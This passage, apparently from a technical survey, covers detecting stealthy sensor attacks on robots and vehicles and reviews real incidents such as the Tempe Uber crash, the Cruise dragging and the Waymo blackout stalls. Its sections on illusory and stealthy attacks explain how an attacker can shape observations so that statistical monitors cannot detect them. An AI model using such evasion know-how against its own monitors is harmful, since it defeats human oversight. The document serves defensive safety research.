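*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed comparing detectors by plotting the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause against the mean time between false alarms. Each detector gives a curve, and a lower curve is better. The usual plot of detection rate against false alarm rate doesn't help here, because a stealthy attacker is never detected.

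For the warehouse robot, the plot would include these points:

| Mean time between false alarms | Single-image test | CUSUM, after the initial error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.76 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 5 minutes | 1.00 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| One shift | 1.25 m/s | 0.40 m/s |

Making false alarms 2,880 times rarer increases the worst drift under the single-image test by about two-thirds. That increase is acceptable for a usable robot, which suggests that engineers should not accept constant false alarms in the hope of stopping a stealthy attacker. The CUSUM column is constant because b does not change. But making false alarms rarer requires a higher τ, which permits a larger error at the start of the attack, and a long-run rate does not show this. For a robot that can hit something within a second, engineers should also plot the worst error over that second.

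### Testing whether the residuals look random

An attacker who holds z at a constant level makes the residuals too regular. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) uses this regularity to detect attacks that CUSUM misses. In normal operation, z is above its median half the time. The paper's detector, CUSIGN, adds 1 to a count when z is above the median and subtracts 1 when it is below. A second count tracks runs in the other direction. Each count restarts when it reaches a limit, and the monitor checks how often it restarts. With a limit of two, each count should restart on one observation in six.

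Bonczek and Bezzo simulated a ground vehicle driving around a 5 m square at 0.5 m/s. Halfway through the 200-second run, they began to falsify its speed measurement, using a constant manipulation in one case and an alternating one in another. In both cases, CUSUM's alarm rate did not change, but CUSIGN's rates moved outside their normal range.

They acknowledge that an attacker can change the size of the measurements while keeping the signs random, so they combine CUSIGN with CUSUM. For the warehouse robot, the sign test would add little against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker could keep z just below its median on half of the images and make up for it on the others. The calculated worst long-run drift would fall only from 0.40 to about 0.38 m/s.

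Testing the sign of the distance residual would do better. To pass, an attacker would have to make half of the readings at least slightly shorter than predicted, which would cut the worst drift to about 0.28 m/s. Further tests of randomness could tighten the bound again, but an attacker who can invent a completely normal sequence will pass them all, because they all check whether the observations look normal.

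### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study attackers who do this. An ε-illusory attack reduces the victim's reward as far as possible, subject to

KL(normal sequences ‖ attacked sequences) ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determines the detection delay, as described in an earlier section. Here it compares the probabilities of whole sequences of observations and actions. If ε is zero, the attack is "perfect", and no detector that relies on those sequences can do better than guessing.

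The paper's simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. Always swapping them does the most damage, but it is detectable because the victim sees the rarer state twice as often as it should. A perfect illusory attack always disguises the rarer state and disguises the more common state half the time, so the victim sees each state as often as it would without an attack. This reduces the victim's expected reward from 1 to 1/6, whereas always swapping the states would reduce it to zero.

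Suppose a third of the warehouse robot's aisles are blocked. An attack of this kind could make every blocked aisle look clear and half of the clear ones look blocked. The camera would still report a third of the aisles as blocked, and no statistical test on those reports would detect the attack. The first collision would expose it, as would a laser scanner that the attacker had not compromised.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned attacks on four simulated control tasks. They gave the victim a learned anomaly detector and a CUSUM rule, tuned to raise a false alarm in 3 per cent of normal episodes. The table compares an ordinary learned attack with an ε-illusory attack that could change the observations by the same amount.

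| Task | Normal reward | Ordinary attack: reward | Ordinary attack: detected | Illusory attack: reward | Illusory attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

The detector flagged illusory attacks about as rarely as normal episodes. Staying undetected limited the damage the attacks did in three of the tasks but made almost no difference in CartPole, where the attacked agent must balance a pole on a cart.

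The researchers also showed videos of the pendulum and the cart to 10 graduate students, who first watched a normal example. The students judged that the system differed from the example in 34 per cent of the normal videos, 32 per cent of those with illusory attacks and over 80 per cent of those with ordinary attacks. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the normal and illusory videos, but a human supervisor who wrongly suspects a third of normal videos would be of little use anyway.

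These attackers had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They could alter every part of the observation, train against the victim's policy and use the simulator's exact model of motion. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted ε to the sensitivity of each task's detector. The victims were ordinary reinforcement-learning agents with no separate safety limit. The theoretical point still applies to a constrained agent, because a cost limit adds no information to its observations.

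### Watermarks and better models

Inventing a normal sequence requires a good model of the machine, so a defender can benefit from knowing the machine better than the attacker does. Rani and Franceschetti make this precise for an agent that has learned the value of its actions but has no explicit model of its surroundings. For each state s and action a, the agent averages

d = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′),

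where Q(s, a) is the total reward it expected, r is the reward it received, V(s′) is the value of the next state it observed, and γ is the discount factor. If the learned values are wrong by at most ε, the average stays between −(1 + γ)ε and (1 + γ)ε in normal operation. Let Φ be the smallest shift in value that the attacker's modelling errors cause for any state and action. During an attack, the average then differs from zero by at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε. The two ranges are separate if

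Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the attacker's errors must shift the value by about 0.4 to be detectable. Rani and Franceschetti prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for their detector to catch attacks without false alarms. They also show that the learning time the agent needs grows in proportion to the attacker's. But the guarantee applies only after a long period of observation, so a collision could happen before the alarm.

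The defender can also use information that the attacker cannot have, such as a watermark, a small, secret, random signal added to the commands. Genuine observations should contain the machine's response to this signal. Rani and Franceschetti describe watermarks as a countermeasure to replay attacks, in which the attacker records normal observations and plays them back.

If the warehouse robot's watermark randomly raises or lowers its speed by 0.1 m/s between images, the distance covered per image changes by 1 cm, a fifth of the normal spread of the residual. The delay formula then gives D = 0.02, so detecting a replayed video would take about 630 images, or just over a minute. Larger speed changes would shorten the delay but make the robot jerk along the aisle. Watermarking is therefore too weak to protect the robot at full speed.

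Watermarking suits the camera test after a stop much better. If the robot turns on the spot by a secret, random angle, a recording is very unlikely to show the same turn. The test still fails against an attacker who can read the commands and generate matching images quickly enough. Al-Eryani also points out that watermarking requires a monitor that can influence the motors as well as read the sensors.

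### When enough sensors remain

The most reliable defence is a measurement that the attacker cannot change. Al-Eryani works out how many such measurements a Simplex switch needs when the defender does not know which ones are false. The system follows

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ and yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ + aₖ,

where x is the state, u the command, w a disturbance, y the list of measurements and v the measurement noise. The attacker adds a, which can take any value on q channels and is zero on the rest. A channel is one stream of measurements. Safety depends on some part of the state, Hx, such as the clear distance ahead.

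Al-Eryani considers a monitor that interrupts the main controller only after Hx has left a predefined trigger region. Without measurement noise, this monitor keeps the system safe against every attack on q channels if and only if the remaining channels still determine Hx after any 2q channels are removed. The proof that this condition is necessary assumes that the main controller can drive the system into the state that the attack conceals.

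The number is 2q because two different explanations can fit the same readings if each treats up to q channels as false. Those channels can differ between the two explanations, which rules out up to 2q channels in total. The remaining channels must be enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Suppose an attacker controls one of a robot's two distance sensors, and the sensors report 6 m and 1 m. Either reading could be false, so the monitor cannot determine whether the robot should stop. If a third sensor also reports 1 m, the distance must be 1 m, because the attacker can falsify only one reading. If the attacker controls two sensors, the robot needs five so that the correct readings outnumber the false ones.

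The warehouse robot has three sensors but does not meet the condition for even one corrupted channel. Removing the camera and the laser scanner leaves only the wheel sensors, which cannot measure the distance to a rack. The robot would need a third way to measure distance, such as radar.

Al-Eryani derived these results for linear models of mobile phone networks, in which the state is the load on each cell and the danger is overload. In a ring of six cells with eight channels, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to protect every cell, two if only one cell mattered for safety, and three if only the total load mattered. Stating the safety limit narrowly can therefore help, though it made no difference when three alternating cells mattered.

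Trusted channels helped more. Three counters that no handset could influence were enough to determine the whole state, so the system could tolerate all six other channels being false at once. With only two such counters, it could tolerate just one.

Likewise, if an attacker can alter the warehouse robot's camera but not its scanner, the monitor can compare the two directly. If each has a typical error of 0.05 m, a threshold that gives one false alarm per shift would limit the camera's undetected error to about a third of a metre, however long the attack lasted. That exceeds the tolerated 0.2 m, so the fallback would need more room, but the error could not build up as it does with a filter.

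Agreement between programs can't replace a trusted sensor if the programs all read the same corrupted sensors. Al-Eryani simulated five software agents that scored one another's reports for consistency. When one agent made a mistake, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. During an attack on the agents' shared measurements, no score fell below 0.48, even though the system left its safe region.

### What noise and model errors change

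With measurement noise, the 2q condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the remaining channels must also be accurate enough. If one of three distance sensors is under attack, any two consistent explanations share at least one unattacked sensor. If each sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m in normal operation, those explanations can differ by up to 0.4 m, so the robot needs that much extra clear floor.

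Errors in an attacker's model of the system can make the attack easier to detect. In Al-Eryani's trials, the attack left detectable traces 92 per cent of the time when the attacker's model had 1 per cent error, and 76 per cent of the time when it had 0.5 per cent error. Errors in the defender's own model, however, can hide a weakness. When Al-Eryani fitted that model to data, an error of about 0.14 per cent changed the result of a yes-or-no test, so the system appeared to tolerate three corrupted channels instead of one. Engineers should therefore check how strongly the remaining measurements depend on Hx, not just whether they depend on it.

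It is uncertain how far the result applies to robots. The basic argument that the condition is necessary holds generally, because a monitor must respond in the same way to two situations that produce identical readings. But the method for checking the condition assumes linear motion and a fixed set of corrupted channels, whereas a camera network is highly nonlinear and an attacker might switch between sensors.

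### Attacks that force the fallback

A monitor with too few sensors can remain safe by working out every state consistent with the readings and starting the fallback if any of them is dangerous. If two distance sensors report 6 m and 1 m, it assumes the distance is 1 m. Without noise, the true state is always among the candidates, so this monitor never misses a danger.

Al-Eryani compared five monitors against one simulated attack that drove the system towards overload:

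| Rule for the monitor | Fallback began | Left the safe region |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a candidate state that the attacker selects | Never | Step 16 |
| Use a least-squares estimate | Step 14 | No |
| Stop whenever the candidates disagree | Step 5 | No |
| Use the most dangerous candidate | Step 13 | No |
| Use the most dangerous candidate, without updating it to the present | Step 18 | Step 16 |

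Using the most dangerous candidate let the main controller run eight steps longer than stopping at any disagreement did. This approach was safe only if the monitor allowed for the age of its estimate. The ordinary least-squares estimate also withstood this attack, but it has no guarantee against other attacks.

The cautious rule, however, lets an attacker who controls one of the two distance sensors stop the robot by reporting an obstacle at 1 m when the aisle is empty. No monitor that uses only those sensors can prevent this without also ignoring a real obstacle that produces the same readings. Al-Eryani shows that if the 2q condition fails, an attacker can keep the system in its fallback permanently.

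With three distance sensors, the other two would outvote the false obstacle. But an attacker could still put a real box in the aisle, and the robot should stop for it. In Al-Eryani's simulated network, attackers could also overwhelm the fallback with real demand. The fallback handled up to two additional sessions per period but failed at five, even though the monitor measured the true load and switched correctly. In a warehouse, an attacker could similarly push a trolley in front of the robot when it is already too close to stop.

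If the robot latches and each reset takes five minutes, 96 forced alarms would use up an eight-hour shift. Returning to normal control automatically would reduce the lost time, provided the return test does not rely on the corrupted sensor. Raising the alarm threshold would make stops harder to force, but it would also let larger errors go undetected.

For other machines, the attacker may want to trigger the fallback. Dash and colleagues note that a drone that lands in response to an attack may come down in a dangerous place or fall into the attacker's hands. If using the fallback does harm, as when a humanoid falls, an attacker can therefore cause that harm at will.

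### SpecGuard, a recovery policy for drones and rovers

Dash and colleagues designed SpecGuard to let a vehicle continue its mission safely instead of stopping. It uses a recovery policy trained by reinforcement learning to follow 12 rules, such as staying within a boundary, above a minimum altitude and at least 5 m from obstacles. The reward measures how well the vehicle complies with each rule, so the policy can correct course before the vehicle breaks a rule. The policy resembles a constrained agent, but its training includes compliance in the reward and sets no separate limit on violations.

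During an attack, SpecGuard reconstructs the vehicle's current state from its earlier ones. Its policy was trained on these reconstructed states, which have much smaller errors than the falsified measurements.

SpecGuard was tested on a simulated drone and rover, with 1,200 missions for each type of attack. Overt attacks added large errors, while stealthy ones added smaller, controlled errors that accumulated. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 5 m of its destination without crashing or stalling. The table compares SpecGuard with two earlier recovery methods.

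| Method | Rules broken, overt (%) | Rules broken, stealthy (%) | Recovered, overt (%) | Recovered, stealthy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 13.5 | 14.8 | 92 | 90 |
| DeLorean | 66 | 70 | 46 | 43 |
| UnRocker | 66 | 86 | 46 | 17 |

The "rules broken" columns give the percentage of the attacks' intended violations that occurred. Without protection, every attack broke a rule. Under overt attack, none of SpecGuard's failed recoveries ended in a collision, whereas about four-fifths of the failures with the other two methods did. Replacing SpecGuard's recovery policy with the original controller raised violations to 60 per cent, and removing state reconstruction raised them to 68 per cent.

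Dash and colleagues ran 20 missions each on a real drone and a real rover, half with overt attacks and half with stealthy ones. The drone recovered in 90 per cent of its missions and the rover in all of them, with no collisions. With only 40 missions, the true collision rate could still be about 7 per cent. The researchers injected the false readings in software, so the tests did not show how hard it is to interfere with a sensor from outside.

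SpecGuard was less effective when an attack affected more than one sensor. In 600 simulated missions with simultaneous attacks on satellite positioning and the gyroscope, it failed to prevent 24 per cent of the violations. This is consistent with the 2q condition, since attacks on more sensors leave fewer correct measurements for state reconstruction.

The main limitation is that the version in the table takes over only after a separate detector has found the attack, so an attack that never raised an alarm would never start the recovery policy. Dash and colleagues took that detector from their earlier work and did not remeasure its accuracy, so their stealthy attacks test recovery from small errors more than detection. They also tried SpecGuard as the main controller, which removes the need for a switch. That version let through 18.7 per cent of the violations under stealthy attack and took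 about three times as long to bring the vehicle back to a safe state.

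## What deployed vehicles, aircraft and drones have shown

Records from deployed machines show which failures happen in practice and what consequences they have, but seldom give failure rates. Missed faults that harm nobody usually go unrecorded, unlike serious accidents, which are investigated. Operators also rarely publish how long their machines ran without trouble.

In the best-documented road cases, one car delayed braking for a hazard it had already detected, another misjudged a collision, and a fleet waited for people to confirm what it should do. These cases do not involve an anomaly detector in the strict sense, but they are useful because each had a trigger, a delay and a fallback. An airliner and a widely used drone autopilot are closer examples of anomaly detection. None of the public records describes a controller trained under an explicit cost limit.

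### Tempe, 2018: a one-second wait before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

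The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. The trouble lay in how the software interpreted what the sensors detected:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
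| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; car suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
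| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

A consistency check might have raised an alarm in time. If the software expects an object to stay still but each scan finds it further across the road, the residual grows. Under its normal limits of 7 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s³ for how fast the braking could build up, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s (44.7 mph), so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The classification had been changing repeatedly since well before then. However, this is hindsight, and a monitor that reacted to every change of classification could have stopped the car constantly.

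Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the normal limits allowed. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

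After the wait, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the suppression began, and it covered about 19 m of that during the wait. But the wait was not the only problem, according to a rough calculation that assumes the brakes respond at once and slow the car at no more than 7 m/s².

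| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 |
| Brake immediately, building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 |
| Brake immediately, building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 |

Removing the wait alone would have lowered the speed by only about 4 mph, because the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. An emergency fallback may therefore need different limits from normal driving, when gentle braking is desirable.

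The operator was the intended fallback. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

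The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It began braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to step clear in most cases.

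After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. It raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. The new software kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and it accounted for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

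Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 m from 25 mph and 29 m from 45 mph. The slower car can wait for clearer evidence before braking, so this result does not show that false alarms would have stayed rare at 45 mph.

Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash. By the earlier reasoning about clean runs, even 50,000 trips without a death would support only a claim that the death rate is below about one in 17,000 trips.

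### San Francisco, 2023: a stopped car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from investigations that Cruise commissioned, parts of which remain redacted.

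Late braking contributed to the first impact. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian 0.78 seconds after she entered its lane. Braking when she entered would have prevented the impact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later.

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to pull over 0.05 seconds later. According to Cruise, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

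The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The investigation found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that looked only for broken components would not have detected a problem.

Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, where other vehicles may hit the car. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, whose risk need not be the lowest possible.

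The robotaxi posed less risk before the manoeuvre because, while stationary, it could avoid hurting the pedestrian further without knowing what was around it. To move safely, it had to know where she was, and it had got that wrong. A fallback designed for a failed sensor or an ordinary breakdown can therefore be unsafe after a collision.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it. He also suggests that the car wait briefly for remote staff. The robotaxi's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged designers to make the cars clear the road quickly.

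A simple monitor stopped a self-driving car that was dragging a pedestrian, although the software never detected that someone was trapped. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so one front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph while the car moved at less than 8 mph, and this mismatch triggered the stop. Without the monitor, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The car changed mode two seconds after the wheel spun, then took three more seconds to stop because the new mode called for a gradual stop.

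Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated their software. It stated in its recall filing that the new version would have kept the car stationary in this crash. The update addresses the car's incorrect response to this type of collision, but Koopman's proposed rule is broader because it does not depend on classifying the collision correctly.

### San Francisco, December 2025: cars waiting for confirmation

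Two years later, on 20 December 2025, robotaxis in San Francisco caused trouble by staying where they were after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

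The sensors were working and the lights were dark, so this was not a perception fault. The confirmation request still resembles an alarm that triggers a latching fallback, which the remote worker resets. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage seemed to expose an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

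The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not the number of cars.

Sixty-three retrievals are fewer than one per 100 dark signals crossed. A success rate of 99 per cent per signal, which might look good in a test report, did not prevent serious disruption when hundreds of cars met the same problem.

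### Why simultaneous fallbacks cost more than their sum

Queueing explains much of the difference. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it had for each car, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so a car waits about half a minute. If a blackout raises demand to 25 requests a minute, the backlog grows by five requests a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer.

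Demand is only a quarter above capacity in this example, but each wait is 30 times as long as usual. Even after demand returns to 10 requests a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the backlog. A real queue would grow more slowly, because cars already waiting make no new requests.

The timing in San Francisco fits this pattern. Some lights had been out since noon, but requests did not rise well above normal until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Reports of stopped cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

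Stopped cars can also trap one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* soon after the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker might give one car permission to proceed while the car in front is still waiting. Staff may therefore need to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

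The blackout also made each obstruction more harmful, because emergency operators were receiving about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day. SFMTA reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

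The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff put emergency work before record-keeping. It also says it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

The earlier rule gave every needless stop the same weight. That is reasonable for one warehouse robot, but when one cause can trigger alarms across a fleet, the rule should give each stop more weight as more machines stop. If flickering lights halted 50 warehouse robots at once, some would block the aisles that staff needed to reach the others.

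Waymo's remedies apply to the whole fleet. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer help requests. This is a sensible use of shared information, since dark signals are expected in a blackout. However, marking a region incorrectly could make every car there less cautious at the same time.

Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. He has argued for a minimum standard for such stops, under which a car would need somewhere acceptable to wait before it could rely on remote help.

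Researchers could not have worked out these figures from public data alone. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined at a hearing on 9 January to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company released the totals three weeks later, but at a hearing in March it still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

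### More robotaxi failures in 2026

On 4 July 2026, heavy holiday traffic held up Waymo's cars in San Francisco again. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A stationary electric car that keeps its computers running eventually drains its battery, so, like the circling aircraft, it is not strictly in a recovery set.

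The last resort is for a person to move the car by hand, and this may also have failed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". He asked the state to require a working override and proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents.

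Regulators had already begun to ask about such events. California Public Utilities Commission staff requested Waymo's procedures for major disruptions in May and approved the company's expansion in August, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

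Waymo used a fleet-wide fallback during a flood on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* says the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another became disabled elsewhere. Withdrawing cars early probably helped, but operators can't do this before an event that nobody forecasts, such as a substation fire.

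Waymo also had the opposite problem in 2026, when cars kept going where they should have stopped. In June, the company issued a recall after cars had driven past signs closing freeway ramps (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 17 November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

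These were missed hazards, not false alarms, and public accounts do not link them to the changes Waymo made after the blackout. Still, the incidents show why a drop in needless stops is weak evidence of improvement on its own, since a fleet that had only become less cautious would have the same drop.

### Qantas flight 72: spikes that passed a filter

An anomaly detector failed on Qantas flight 72 on 7 October 2008. The Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

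The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011), in *In-flight upset*, traced the accident to one of the aircraft's three air data units. The unit had begun to send short spikes of false data without marking them as invalid. Among other things, the units report the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers filtered these readings as follows:

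1. They normally used the average of the first two readings.
2. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.

A single short spike was harmless, because the computers ignored it during the 1.2 seconds and it was too brief to cause a rejection. But when that period ended, they accepted the current readings without the same check, so a second spike present at that moment passed through the filter.

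The false readings were about 50 degrees, when the true angle was about 2 degrees. An aircraft would have stalled at 50 degrees, so the computers' stall protection responded to the false readings by pushing the nose down, which caused the harm.

The aircraft had enough information to avoid this. Two of the three readings were correct, so the median would have stayed near 2 degrees throughout. However, the filter briefly stopped comparing the readings with the median. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

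The investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Random trials alone would need about 84 million hours without an event to show that the rate was below one in 28 million hours. A test that placed two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have exposed the flaw in seconds. Engineers should therefore test a filter's timing directly, using faults that begin and end just as its timers expire.

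### Auto GCAS and the last moment to act

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is an example of a successful fallback. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force has used it since 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

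Auto GCAS's designers ranked "do no harm" as their first aim, avoiding interference with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. The ranking reflects the danger of nuisance activations. A needless pull-up could disrupt a low-level flight or a formation, and pilots might turn the system off if this happened often. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when its recovery can still work.

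Uber also made its car wait because of false alarms, but always for one second, however much room was left. Auto GCAS calculates how long it can wait from the recovery it would have to fly. A warehouse robot could do the same by requiring strong evidence of a fault when it has six metres of clear floor and much weaker evidence when it has two.

The number of pilots saved is not enough to measure how reliable Auto GCAS is. Calculating its rates of missed hazards and false alarms also requires counts of the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it activated needlessly. Because Auto GCAS detects hazards and relies on good navigation data to do so, its record is also little evidence of how well a monitor detects bad data.

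### A drone failsafe and a learned fighter pilot

ArduPilot, a free autopilot for drones and other vehicles, includes an anomaly detector. It estimates the vehicle's position and attitude with an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear motion. The filter's residuals give separate scores for the compass, position and velocity, where 0 means very trustworthy and 1 very untrustworthy. According to the project's documentation, a failsafe starts when any two scores exceed a threshold, 0.8 by default, for one second. A multicopter then normally lands if it is in a mode that needs a position.

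The software measures that second with a counter. Ten times a second, it adds one if the scores are bad and subtracts one if they are good, without going below zero. It raises the alarm when the count reaches 10. This resembles the cumulative sum test, but every bad reading counts equally, however extreme.

The counter handles intermittent faults better than a timer that restarts after every good reading. If a fraction p of checks find a bad reading, the count rises by an average of 2p − 1 per check. A fault that affects 60 per cent of checks takes about 50 checks, or five seconds, to raise the alarm. A fault that affects fewer than half may never raise it unless the bad readings come in a long burst. Regular short spikes like those on flight 72 could also go undetected.

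Landing is not always safe either. Without a reliable position, the drone may drift with the wind as it descends, and it cannot detect whether it is above a road. Fallback-Safe MPC avoided this problem in simulation by planning the landing in advance. Pilots using ArduPilot can instead switch to a manual mode and steer, if someone is watching the drone.

The US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2024 that software trained by machine learning had flown a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62A, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights included mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

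Even if all 21 flights had passed without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13 per cent of flights. The trials show that a learned controller can operate a fast aircraft under supervision. They provide much less evidence about the fallback, because the pilots did not have to use it in the dogfights.

### Delay, false alarms and fallbacks compared

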